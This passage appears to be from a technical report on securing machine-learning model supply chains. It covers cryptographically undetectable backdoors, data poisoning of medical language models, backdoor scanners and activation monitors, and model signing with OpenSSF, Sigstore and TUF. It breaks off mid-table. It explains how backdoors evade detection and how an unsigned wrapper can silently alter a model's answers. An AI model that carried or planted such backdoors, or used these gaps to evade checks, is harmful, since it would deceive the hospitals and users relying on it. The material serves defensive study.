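*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

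In the *black-box* result, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. The attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, the same tool that protects a manifest. The altered model checks whether small details of the input contain a valid signature and changes its answer if they do. Without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and the proof assumes that nobody can feasibly do that. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model can't find an input on which they differ, and seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

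This guarantee does not hold against someone who examines the files. A signature check takes up space in the network, so an inspector might find it. Reese and colleagues consider structural changes relatively easy to discover, because most models use well-known published designs and any deviation needs an explanation.

In the *white-box* result, the tester has the complete model and its training data but still can't tell whether the model contains a backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: those that use a technique called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. DenseNet-121 and modern language models are neither kind. The proof also requires the attacker to control the random numbers used in training, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems believed to be hard have no efficient solution. Goldwasser and colleagues call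 the result a proof of concept and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

The black-box result is therefore a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is clean, but it does not mean that all backdoors are undetectable.

Neither result prevents a hash comparison from detecting a backdoor added after training. The proofs are most troubling when the attacker trained the model, as in the bank example, because there is no clean original to compare it with.

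Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned training data. The model must learn from examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with this.

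The defender still needs labelled examples of the trigger, which may be impossible to get before an attack. Kaneko's result is also about working out the rule behind a backdoor, not detecting that a model has one, and it does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. So, at least in theory, someone who can edit the weights can hide a backdoor better than someone who can only poison labels.

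A user could try to disable a possible backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can work if the user knows how much the trigger changes the input. But an attacker who expects the noise can choose a trigger that makes a larger change, and too much noise would make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

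### What detection methods find in practice

Most attackers will not use backdoors that are mathematically proven to be hard to detect, so detection methods can still be useful. TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, tested two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models because the traces of a backdoor become too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computing power, but arguably did better in the programme's competitions.

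Both have limits. A method that works for images often fails for text, and a detector with a good average score can still do badly against a particular attack. In a test on models that recognise Android malware, the best existing detector averaged 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, but it scored only 0.62 against one type of attack. Removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still an unsolved problem. The report even calls large language models a "security crisis", because they accept far too many possible inputs to search.

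Microsoft has since developed Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner for language models. It tries to get a model to reproduce examples from its poisoned training data, then looks for repeated phrases in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results for models of up to 14 billion weights, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

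The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reproduces it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from that model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A backdoor edited into the weights might be even harder for this scanner to find, because there may be no poisoned training examples for the model to reproduce.

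Other methods look at a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with one and eight billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites similar monitors that detected when a test model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. Such a monitor might stop an attack in progress, but a hospital could not use it to check before installation whether a model is clean.

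Targeted edits of facts may leave clearer traces than backdoors. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) inferred the inserted answer from the changed weights alone with up to 99% accuracy and reversed up to 94% of the edits. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) recovers the subject of an edit from the changes in the weights. Both methods rely on the regular pattern that known editing formulas produce, so an attacker who alters the weights in another way may evade them.

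TrojAI found detection significantly easier when a suspect model was a modified copy of a known one, because the inspector could subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. When a model is altered in transit, the manufacturer has the clean copy needed for this comparison, which can also help investigators find out what the attacker wanted.

### Poisoned training data

None of these comparisons helps if the model was harmful from the start. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation to language models' training data. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more likely to spread medical errors, but they still did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one experiment, 2,000 false articles, or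 one million of 100 billion tokens, led to 4.8% more harmful content.

An attacker who poisons the training data needs no access to the model or to the computers that train it. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, so publishing false articles where developers are likely to find them may be enough. But the attacker has less control over the result than someone who edits the weights. When Han and colleagues compared their edits with fine-tuning on false statements, which they consider similar to data poisoning, the edits were more successful and affected unrelated answers less.

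It matters to the hospital whether tampering happens before or after the manufacturer signs the model. If the lung-nodule detector's weights are edited after signing, they no longer match the manifest. But if someone adds a small white square to some of the training scans and labels them "no nodule", the research team trains the backdoor into the model, and the manufacturer signs it in good faith.

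Defences against poisoning therefore have to examine the training data or the model's answers. Alber and colleagues checked answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical terms, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Their F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, was 85.7%, which implies that roughly one warning in five was false. The same check might catch a false statement that someone had edited into the weights, because it doesn't depend on how the error got into the model. It would not help with the lung-nodule detector, which produces boxes on a scan rather than statements that can be looked up.

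## How does signing a model work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A hospital can detect an edit to a model's weights by comparing hashes, and a signature from the manufacturer gives the hospital hashes it can trust.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for such signatures. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free program that signs and verifies models of any size and file format. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Its leaders, who work at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, published the format as a specification two months later, in June 2025.

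### From a folder of files to a signature

The signer runs the program on the folder that holds the model package. Red Hat describes the layers that the program builds up:

1. The program lists the files in the folder, leaving out any that the signer excludes. By default it also skips the files of Git, a system for tracking versions.
2. It computes a hash of each remaining file.
3. It writes the manifest, which pairs each file's path with its hash. The manifest takes the form of an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software.
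4. It signs the manifest with the private key and puts the manifest and the signature into one envelope.
5. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a single file called a Sigstore bundle.

A package with files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ at paths *p*₁ to *p*ₙ has the manifest *M* = {(*p*₁, *H*(*f*₁)), …, (*p*ₙ, *H*(*f*ₙ))}. The signer computes one signature, however many files there are, as *s* = Sign(*k*, *M*), where *k* is the private key.

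The signature is *detached*, meaning it is stored in a separate file and doesn't change the model's files. CoSAI prefers this to storing the signature inside the model, which would require changing every model format.

Red Hat points out that signing each file separately would let users mix signed files that don't belong together. Suppose the manufacturer changes the voxel spacing between two releases. An attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's preprocessing settings, and each file would still have a valid signature. With OMS, the combination fails verification because no signed manifest lists both files' hashes.

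To verify a package, the hospital's software checks three conditions:

- The key or certificate belongs to the signer that the hospital expects.
- The signature *s* is valid for the manifest *M*.
- The files on disk are the ones listed in *M*, and each has the listed hash.

CoSAI recommends this order, with identity first, because a valid signature from an unknown party is worth nothing to the hospital.

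A signature does not protect files that the signer excluded. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the program has recorded the names of these files in the signature since version 1.1.0, and it can automatically skip them during verification. A careful user would therefore read the list of excluded files as well as the verification result.

### A package with three files

Suppose the manufacturer signs a small version of the lung-nodule package. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

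| File | Contents | Hash in the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | The learned weights | 9f2c…71ab |
| preprocessing.json | Voxel size and coordinate convention | 4be0…c35d |
| settings.json | Score threshold of 0.5 | d817…0e92 |

The hospital downloads the three files and the signature, and tells the program to expect the manufacturer's identity. The outcome depends on what has happened to the package since the manufacturer signed it:

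| What has happened | Signature on the manifest | Files compared with the manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | All match | Pass |
| One byte changed: the threshold is now 0.9 | Valid | Wrong hash for settings.json | Fail |
| Someone deleted preprocessing.json | Valid | A listed file is missing | Fail |
| Someone added loader.py | Valid | An unlisted file is present | Fail by default |
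| An attacker changed settings.json and its hash in the manifest | Invalid | No comparison needed | Fail |
| An attacker changed settings.json and signed a new manifest with their own key | Valid, but from the wrong signer | All match | Fail |

Red Hat tested this by deleting config.json from a signed language model in IBM's Granite family, and the program reported "Signature mismatch". That message is vague, because the signature was intact and the problem was the missing file. Version 1.1.0 added details of the cause to the error.

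The hospital's own correction to the coordinate setting also makes the check fail, so a failure doesn't prove an attack. The hospital could check the original package and then sign its corrected version with its own key, so that later checks compare the files with the version it approved.

The added file matters because the loading software might run it. A user can set the program to ignore unlisted files, which is convenient if other software writes logs into the folder, but the check would then pass even if loader.py were malicious.

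In the last row, the attacker's package is consistent in every respect, and only the signer's identity shows that it isn't genuine. Users must therefore specify whom to trust when they configure verification. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for the program's library, explains that there is no sensible default. For a Granite model, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to name a particular IBM email address as the expected signer.

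The checking program can also be wrong. Before version 1.0.1, a bug made the command-line program report success and return the exit code for success even when verification had failed. A hospital script that relied on this code would have loaded a tampered model. Staff can catch this kind of bug by changing one byte in a spare copy of the model and confirming that the check fails.

### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

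OMS lets the signer choose how to link a key to a name, and that choice determines what the hospital must obtain and trust.

A bare key is a pair of keys with no name attached. The manufacturer can give the hospital its public key when they sign their contract, so the hospital needs no outside authority. This works well for a few suppliers, but with many, the hospital must track which key belongs to whom, and each supplier needs a safe way to announce a new key. Since version 1.1.0, the program has supported keeping the private key in a special hardware device.

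With an organisational certificate, the hospital trusts a root certificate, and the manufacturer can issue new signing keys beneath it without contacting every customer. NVIDIA uses certificates for the models in NGC, its online catalogue. *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download NVIDIA's public certificate, which also comes from NGC, and give it to the verification program. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or obtained it some other way, would notice the change.

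Sigstore lets a signer log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account instead of keeping a long-lived key. Its certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account and is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log to which it can only add entries. The bundle contains proof of the log entry, including its time, which shows that the signer used the certificate before it expired. A hospital can therefore still verify the model years later.

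The log also helps expose misuse. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of an employee who secretly releases a model in the company's name. The employee can't get a normal Sigstore signature without leaving a public entry in the log. But the entry only helps if someone at the company looks for it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A manufacturer that doesn't want to reveal when it signs models can run a private Sigstore service.

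Anyone with a suitable account, including an attacker, can get a Sigstore certificate. The certificate shows that the signer controlled the account, so a label such as "signed with Sigstore" means little until the user checks which account the signer used. Sigstore can also issue a certificate to an automated process, such as a particular workflow in a GitHub repository. The hospital could then require a signature from the manufacturer's release process and reject one from an individual employee.

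### What success proves

A successful check proves that someone who controlled the expected key or account signed a manifest of the files' hashes, and that the files still matched those hashes at the time of the check. This holds whether the package came from the official registry, a mirror or a memory stick. Signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, as CoSAI concludes, but only for users who verify every package and refuse unsigned ones, because a distributor can remove the signature.

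A valid signature does not prove that the model is safe, accurate or free of backdoors, since the manufacturer may have unknowingly signed a poisoned model. It also does not prove that the model is current. An attacker could replace this year's package with last year's, which has a known fault and a genuine signature, so the hospital has to check the version too.

Some of the format's supporters claim more than this. Maruseac and colleagues write that OMS enables organisations to verify the "trustworthiness" of models. Signing helps against a poisoned model only if someone substitutes it for the signed one, but Red Hat lists help against poisoned models and datasets among the benefits of signing. CoSAI suggests that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence. It seems at least as likely to expose them to such claims, because the signature is strong evidence that a faulty model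 came from the producer.

Signers can make further claims, however. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds:

- An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash.
- A provenance claim states that someone made the model by a certain process from certain inputs.
- A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a test.

All three end with "as attested by identity A". If the manufacturer signs the statement that its detector found 90% of the nodules in a test set, the hospital knows that the manufacturer made this claim and that nobody has altered it, but the score can still be false. Signing makes the manufacturer accountable, because it can't easily deny the claim later, and customers who discover that the claim is false can stop trusting that signer. OMS can include such statements, but version 1.1.1 of the program mainly signs file hashes and leaves model descriptions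 for the future.

### The cost of hashing a large model

Signing is quick because the program signs only the short manifest, but hashing takes longer because it has to read every byte of the model.

A standard hash such as SHA-256 divides a file into small blocks and combines each block with the result of the previous one. It can't start on the second half of the file before finishing the first, so extra processor cores don't speed up the hashing of a single file.

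Gan and Ghodsi found that an ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that occupied 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take about five minutes. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Intel researchers Spoczynski and Melara (2025) also put the time for 100 gigabytes at several minutes. But they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Their figures are best read as rough estimates, since the time depends heavily on the processor and the hash function.

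For many medical imaging models, the hashing time hardly matters. The smallest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, the image classifier ResNet152, takes up 270 megabytes. Even at the slowest rate above, a CPU could hash it in less than a second. Hashing time becomes a problem for a company that runs many large language models and starts new copies of them throughout the day.

One remedy is to divide the work among cores. A manifest already lets them hash different files at the same time. The signing program can also split a large file into pieces called shards and list a hash for each one.

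### Hash trees

A *Merkle tree* takes this idea further. Suppose a file has four blocks, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The program hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

- *H*_AB = *H*(*H*(*A*), *H*(*B*))
- *H*_CD = *H*(*H*(*C*), *H*(*D*))
- root = *H*(*H*_AB, *H*_CD)

The root serves as the file's hash, and changing any block changes the root. Each block is hashed independently, so a machine with thousands of small processing units can hash thousands of blocks at once.

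A tree also reduces the hashing needed after an update. If the developer changes only *C*, the program computes a new *H*(*C*), *H*_CD and root, and reuses the stored values for *D* and for *A* and *B* together. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, GPT2-XL has about a million blocks and its tree has about twenty levels. After a change to one block, the program computes only about twenty new hashes, whereas with a sequential hash it would normally have to process the whole file again.

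This shortcut helps a developer who knows which part has changed and trusts the stored values for the rest. But a hospital checking the file for tampering still has to read and hash every block, because an attacker could have changed any of them. It also has to build the tree the same way as the signer, because the root of a tree differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

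Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many small processing units suit hash trees well. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry, which hashes a model's weights after they have arrived in the GPU's memory. They compared it with the standard Sigstore method on a CPU:

| Method on the GPU | Speed relative to the CPU |
|---|---|
| Merkle tree with SHA-256, all versions and models (RTX A6000) | 1.1 to 30 times |
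| Merkle tree with SHA-256, GPT2-XL, fastest version (A100) | 52.4 times |
| Merkle tree with SHA-3, GPT2-XL, fastest version (RTX A6000) | 269 times |

The gain with SHA-256 is smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The figure of 269 is therefore a poor guide to the gain for a hospital that uses ordinary SHA-256 signatures. The comparison also involves two changes, in hardware and in hashing method, since the CPU hashed the model in sequence while the GPU used a tree. A CPU with many cores would presumably get some of the gain by using a tree too.

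The fastest version of Sentry hashes the weights in place and needs only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A slower version produces a separate hash for each layer of the network. If a developer claimed to have retrained only the last few layers, an auditor could use these hashes to confirm that the other layers were unchanged.

Gan and Ghodsi also tested *lattice hashing*, which hashes each block together with its position and adds up the results. When a block changes, the program subtracts the old block's hash from the total and adds the new block's. They also use this method for training data, because the total stays the same when the training program shuffles the examples.

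Sentry works only on NVIDIA GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi designed it for systems that load a model straight from storage into GPU memory, but their test machine used a compatibility mode that still passed the data through the CPU's memory, so they have not measured the full benefit of direct loading. Sentry also hashes only the weights, so a user still has to check the settings, templates and loading code separately.

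Spoczynski and Melara describe a similar system for Intel's GPUs. They wrote GPU code for two standard hash functions, SHA-256 and SHA-384, and connected it to PyTorch. They claim that it cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no measured times. Their figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can apply only to data already in the GPU's memory. By their account, the connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so transferring one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds.

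Two of the listed capabilities were not yet available: verification that an attacker on the same machine can't tamper with, and proof from the hardware that the verification took place. Both depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a protected area from the CPU to the GPU.

### The gap between the CPU check and the GPU

Spoczynski and Melara argue for GPU hashing mainly on security grounds. Usually, the CPU reads the model into its own memory and hashes it there. The computer then copies the model over an internal connection to the GPU, which runs it. An attacker who can write to the GPU's memory or interfere with the connection can change the weights between the check and the first scan. This is a check-to-use gap like the one in Diffusers, but inside a single machine. If the GPU hashes the copy it is about to run, changes made on the way show up in the hash.

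Slow checks also create a security gap, according to Spoczynski and Melara. If a check takes several minutes, operators are tempted to store the result and rely on it the next time the model starts. If someone changed the model in the meantime, the stored result would still be "verified".

The reasoning is sound, but the sample code in their paper doesn't achieve what they describe. It reads the model file and hashes the contents on the GPU, then calls PyTorch's ordinary loading function, which reads the file again into the CPU's memory. A host administrator could replace the file between the two reads, and the GPU would run unchecked weights. Sentry avoids this problem by hashing the weights already in the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi still assume that the user's machine runs the check honestly, but an attacker who controls the machine could skip it, so both papers suggest hardware protection.

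For a model as small as the lung-nodule detector, the hospital's software can read each file into memory once, hash that copy and load the model from it, without any GPU hashing. Later changes to the file on disk then don't affect the running model. An attacker would have to alter the server's memory instead, which usually takes more skill and higher privileges than replacing a file.

### When to sign and when to verify

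CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and users to verify as late as possible, so that little time remains in which an unnoticed change could happen. Applied to the lung-nodule route, its guidance looks like this:

| Point on the route | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | The research team signs the weights | – |
| Handover to the manufacturer | – | The manufacturer checks the team's signature |
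| Conversion and packaging | The manufacturer signs the new package | – |
| Publication | The manufacturer can sign again to confirm the release | The registry checks the upload |
| Download | – | The hospital checks the package |
| Every load | – | The hospital checks again, just before loading |

The first signature guards against insiders who alter the model between training and publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them in NGC, so NVIDIA's signature alone can't reveal such a change.

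After conversion or further training, the model needs a new signature. The manufacturer verifies the model it receives, then signs the modified version.

The registry's check is the least important one for the hospital, which should verify the package anyway. CoSAI still recommends the check because it protects the registry's own systems and lets the registry reject an upload with an invalid signature or files missing from the manifest.

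Under CoSAI's approach, the hospital would have a written policy setting out which identities to accept. The policy can also contain rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files. Software can enforce the policy automatically. For example, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates signed models in Kubernetes, which many organisations use to run software across groups of servers.

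CoSAI describes three levels of maturity that organisations can reach in stages. At the first, the hospital checks that the manufacturer signed the package and that the files are unchanged. At the second, signatures form a chain, so the hospital can trace the package back to the research team's weights. At the third, signed statements about training data and test results accompany the model, and the hospital's software checks them against its policy. A supplier at the first level can't provide the evidence that a customer at the third level wants, so the customer has to decide in advance whether to accept a partial check or reject the model.

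## Where does signing fall short in practice?

A hospital can run a signature check correctly and still load a harmful model if the signature covers too few files, someone has stolen the signing key, or the signed version is out of date. Many organisations also never run the check. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies take work that the signing program doesn't do.

### Files outside the signature

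The OMS program signs nearly every file in a model's folder by default. But some organisations sign only the weights or the software package around them, and leave out scripts, templates and settings that their staff expect to edit. Arif, Lou and Zheng built an attack that uses only these kinds of files (*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, 2026).

Their attacker takes a genuine model and uploads it again with the weights unchanged. Two other files come with it: a *wrapper*, the script that prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file with settings for the wrapper. The wrapper *W* contains an inconspicuous piece of text, the marker *m*. The metadata file contains two values that the attacker has computed with a secret key *k*:

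- *a* = HMAC(*k*, *m*), a hash of the marker that nobody can compute without the key
- *h* = *H*(*N*(*W*)), a hash of the wrapper after a step *N* that removes comments and evens out spaces

When the model runs, the wrapper computes both values again. If both match those in the metadata file, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, it passes the answer on unchanged. The attack is called conjunctive because both values must match. Someone who reads only the metadata file sees two meaningless strings of characters, but a careful reader of the wrapper could still find the code that alters the answer.

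Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models, including commercial ones such as GPT-5.4-mini. The wrapper changed the answer only when both values matched. Without a defence, the inserted text appeared in 90% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. When the defender checked a signature that didn't cover the wrapper and metadata, the rate was still 73% to 82%. The drop is puzzling, because a successful signature check doesn't alter a model's answers. The researchers attribute such differences to formatting, parsing and filtering. These might explain why a content filter lowers the rate, but hardly why a signature check does.

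For ethical reasons, the inserted text was harmless, usually a banner or a disclaimer. Attempts to reorder recommendations worked in only 17% of cases because few answers contained a list. The wrapper also needs the secret key to be on the victim's machine, for instance in an environment variable, but the attacker in this scenario has no other access to that machine. A real attacker would probably use a simpler wrapper without a key, which would be easier to spot but would change answers just as well.

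In an appendix, Arif and colleagues concede that their attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release, including the wrapper and metadata, and the user verifies the signature when running the model. The user must also accept only the original publisher's signature. The study is therefore evidence only against partial signing.

The same gap can exist in a hospital, where the software that draws boxes around suspected nodules may come from a different folder or supplier than the model. If that software is unsigned, an attacker could make it hide some boxes without changing the model package.

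Arif and colleagues also propose a program that compares the wrapper's hash with a trusted value and records the hash for every answer. The record would help investigators identify which wrapper produced a suspicious result. But the program ignores differences in spacing, and in Python the spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong to an if-statement, so an attacker might be able to change what a Python wrapper does without changing this hash. An ordinary hash of the exact file doesn't have this weakness.

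Leaving files out is harmless if nothing that loads or runs the model reads them. IBM's command for verifying a Granite model skips `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a repository's history, and `.gitattributes`, which tells Git how to handle certain files. The model runs without either, but the `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when someone uses certain commands. Git doesn't copy hooks when a user clones a repository, but they are included if someone copies the whole folder from a memory stick. The hospital can avoid this by copying only the verified files to its server. By contrast, skipping all JSON or Python files would reopen the gap that Arif and colleagues exploited.

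### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

An attacker who steals the manufacturer's private key can sign an altered detector, and the hospital's check will succeed. Practitioners also find keys hard to manage. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations. Ten named key management as a problem, more than named any other. They had trouble storing private keys and getting public keys to users.

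Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but attackers can target the signer's account instead. An attacker who takes over the manufacturer's email account can obtain a genuine certificate in its name. GitHub has a similar weakness because it automatically uses its own key to sign most changes that users make through its website. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and edits a file there would normally get a valid signature.

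*Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 attack on the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap. An attacker with legitimate access to one of the project's repositories changed a single file and redirected nearly $3 million. GitHub did not flag the change because the attacker used valid credentials.

One remedy is to require signatures from two people, so that one stolen key or account is not enough. An OMS signature is a separate file, so the manufacturer could publish two for the same package and the hospital could require both. The manufacturer can also keep its key in a hardware device, which makes the key much harder to copy. However, an intruder who can send requests to the device may still get a signature.

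A manufacturer can learn of a hijacked account from Sigstore's public log only if it monitors the log. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners about Sigstore, and hardly any mentioned doing so. The participants' roles and years of experience match those in the study of signing in general almost line by line, so the two studies seem to use largely the same interviews and should not count as independent evidence.

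After a signing key is stolen, the manufacturer has to work out which signatures can still be trusted. If a thief copied the key on 3 June, packages signed in May are genuine, but the thief can set a computer's clock back and sign an altered package with a date in May. The hospital therefore can't rely on a date written by the signer. It can tell genuine packages from altered ones if an independent service recorded the time of each signature, as Sigstore's log does. Otherwise the manufacturer has to sign all its current packages again with a new key.

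### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose release 3 of the lung-nodule detector misses nodules near the chest wall, and release 4 fixes this. An attacker who controls the registry can carry out a *rollback attack* by offering release 3, which still has a valid signature, as the newest version.

Signing the version number helps only a little. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* notes that an OMS signature can include optional details such as the version. A signed version number prevents an attacker from relabelling release 3 as release 4, but the hospital can't learn from it that release 4 exists.

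The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure software updates, solves this with signed lists that have their own version numbers and expiry dates. A main list names the available files and their hashes. A second file records the current version number of the main list, and a third, the timestamp file, points to the current copy of the second. The publisher renews the timestamp file often, for example every day. The hospital's software would then check for updates as follows:

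1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
2. It rejects the file if the expiry date has passed or the version number is lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It follows the timestamp file to the other two files and applies the same tests to them.
4. It downloads the model and compares its hash with the one in the main list.

Suppose the hospital last accepted version 12 of the main list. If an attacker sends version 11, which still recommends release 3, it fails the second test. The attacker can instead keep sending the files for version 12 after the manufacturer has published version 13. These files pass until the timestamp file expires, so a timestamp file valid for seven days lets the attacker hide an update for at most that long. A newly installed server has no earlier version number to compare against, so only the expiry date protects it. The server's clock also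 has to be right, because an attacker who turns it back can make an expired file look valid.

TUF uses separate keys for the timestamp file and the main list. The publisher uses the timestamp key so often that it has to be on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal. But a thief with only that key can't add an altered model to the main list. The publisher can keep the main list's keys offline and require several people to sign the list.

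A hospital may need to stay on release 4 after release 5 comes out, because it has tested and approved only release 4. TUF allows for this, because the main list can contain several releases. The manufacturer withdraws a faulty release by publishing a new list without it. The hospital also needs its own record of the release it has approved, so that an update doesn't replace the model automatically.

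Expiry dates create their own risk. If the manufacturer's update service is down for longer than the timestamp file is valid, the check will fail at every hospital. It would be sensible for an expired file to block new installations and alert staff, but not to switch off a detector that radiologists are already using.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys users need to check its certificates. This keeps the keys current but doesn't help users determine whether a signed model is current.

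### Revocation that doesn't reach the user

To *revoke* a key or certificate is to declare that nobody should trust it any longer, but this has no effect on a hospital that never receives the declaration. If the hospital saved the manufacturer's public key when it signed the contract, that copy will still verify packages after the manufacturer announces on its website that the matching private key was stolen. It is convenient to be able to verify a package years later without contacting anyone, but a check done this way may miss a revocation.

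How the hospital can get the news depends on the type of key:

- **Bare key:** The manufacturer has to contact every customer, and each customer has to delete the old key. The new key must arrive by a route that the thief doesn't control.
- **Organisational certificate:** The certificate authority can publish a list of revoked certificates. The hospital's software has to download this list regularly and refuse to continue if it can't get a recent copy.
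- **Sigstore:** The certificate expires within minutes, so revoking it would achieve little. The hospital instead has to change its policy, for example by rejecting anything that the hijacked account signed between 3 and 10 June.

Under TUF, the hospital's software can pick up key changes during its normal update check. The publisher lists the valid keys in a signed file. Each new version of that file must be signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones, so a thief with only one key can't change the list.

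Software developers rarely revoke their keys. Shittu and colleagues examined 208,546 public keys that users had registered with GitHub. Only 2.81% had an expiry date, partly because the most common type of key has no field for one. Of the keys that had expired, 99.81% had never been revoked. An expired key doesn't need to be revoked if every verifier checks the date, so it's more worrying that the owners had added another key within 30 days of the expiry date in only 15.79% of cases. This suggests that few of them plan to replace their keys.

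These were mostly individual developers, and some of the keys were used only for logging in. A device manufacturer has far fewer keys and a contract with each customer, so it should be able to do better. It could test this by replacing a key once a year and counting how many hospitals still accept the old one.

### Checks that users skip or that accept any signer

All 18 practitioners in the study of signing in general said that their teams sign their final products. Far fewer verify the signatures they receive. Kalu and colleagues recorded these numbers:

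| Item | Practitioners whose teams sign it | Practitioners whose teams verify the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by the team's own developers | 14 | 3 |
| Result of the build (the finished program files) | 14 | 2, before deployment |
| Final product | 18 | Unknown, because this is up to customers |
| Components from outside suppliers | – | 3, not always |

One participant said of their team's own code, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." (A commit is a recorded set of changes.) Another said that, as far as they knew, no customers verified the signatures on their company's products.

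A hospital that downloads a model is in the position described in the last row. Hospitals with small security teams probably verify signatures even less often than the participants, who were experienced security specialists, many of them found through organisations that promote signing. But 18 people are too few to estimate a rate, and the participants had other ways of checking outside components, such as scanning the code. Code scanning doesn't work for weights, so a hospital that skips the signature check has fewer other ways to check the model.

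Some users may assume that a model's signature has been checked because the model is labelled as signed. NGC displays a "Signed" badge on the pages of signed models, but anyone who controlled the catalogue could display the same badge beside an altered file.

A script can also check a package's signature and still accept any signer. If it reads the expected email address from a text file in the downloaded package, an attacker can alter the package, sign it with their own account and write that account's address in the file. IBM's instructions avoid this by specifying IBM's email address and the login service that must confirm it. The login service matters because another service might confirm the same address without checking who owns it.

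The hospital should therefore store the expected signer outside the package, where only a few administrators can change it. The loading software should refuse to start a model if the check fails or the signature is missing. Staff can test the check by signing a spare copy with their own key. If the software loads the copy, the check accepts signers it should reject.

### How widely publishers sign

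A hospital can refuse unsigned models only if the publishers it depends on sign theirs. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to offer such signatures. IBM signs Granite models but describes the feature as experimental and warns that changes may break it. Google has also worked on signing with Kaggle, its platform for datasets and models. These efforts show that large publishers can sign models routinely, but they don't show how many users verify the signatures.

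Older figures show how much depends on the platform. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how many of the existing signatures were sound, meaning that a user could find the key and verify the signature:

| Registry | What it distributes | Approach to signing | Sound signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
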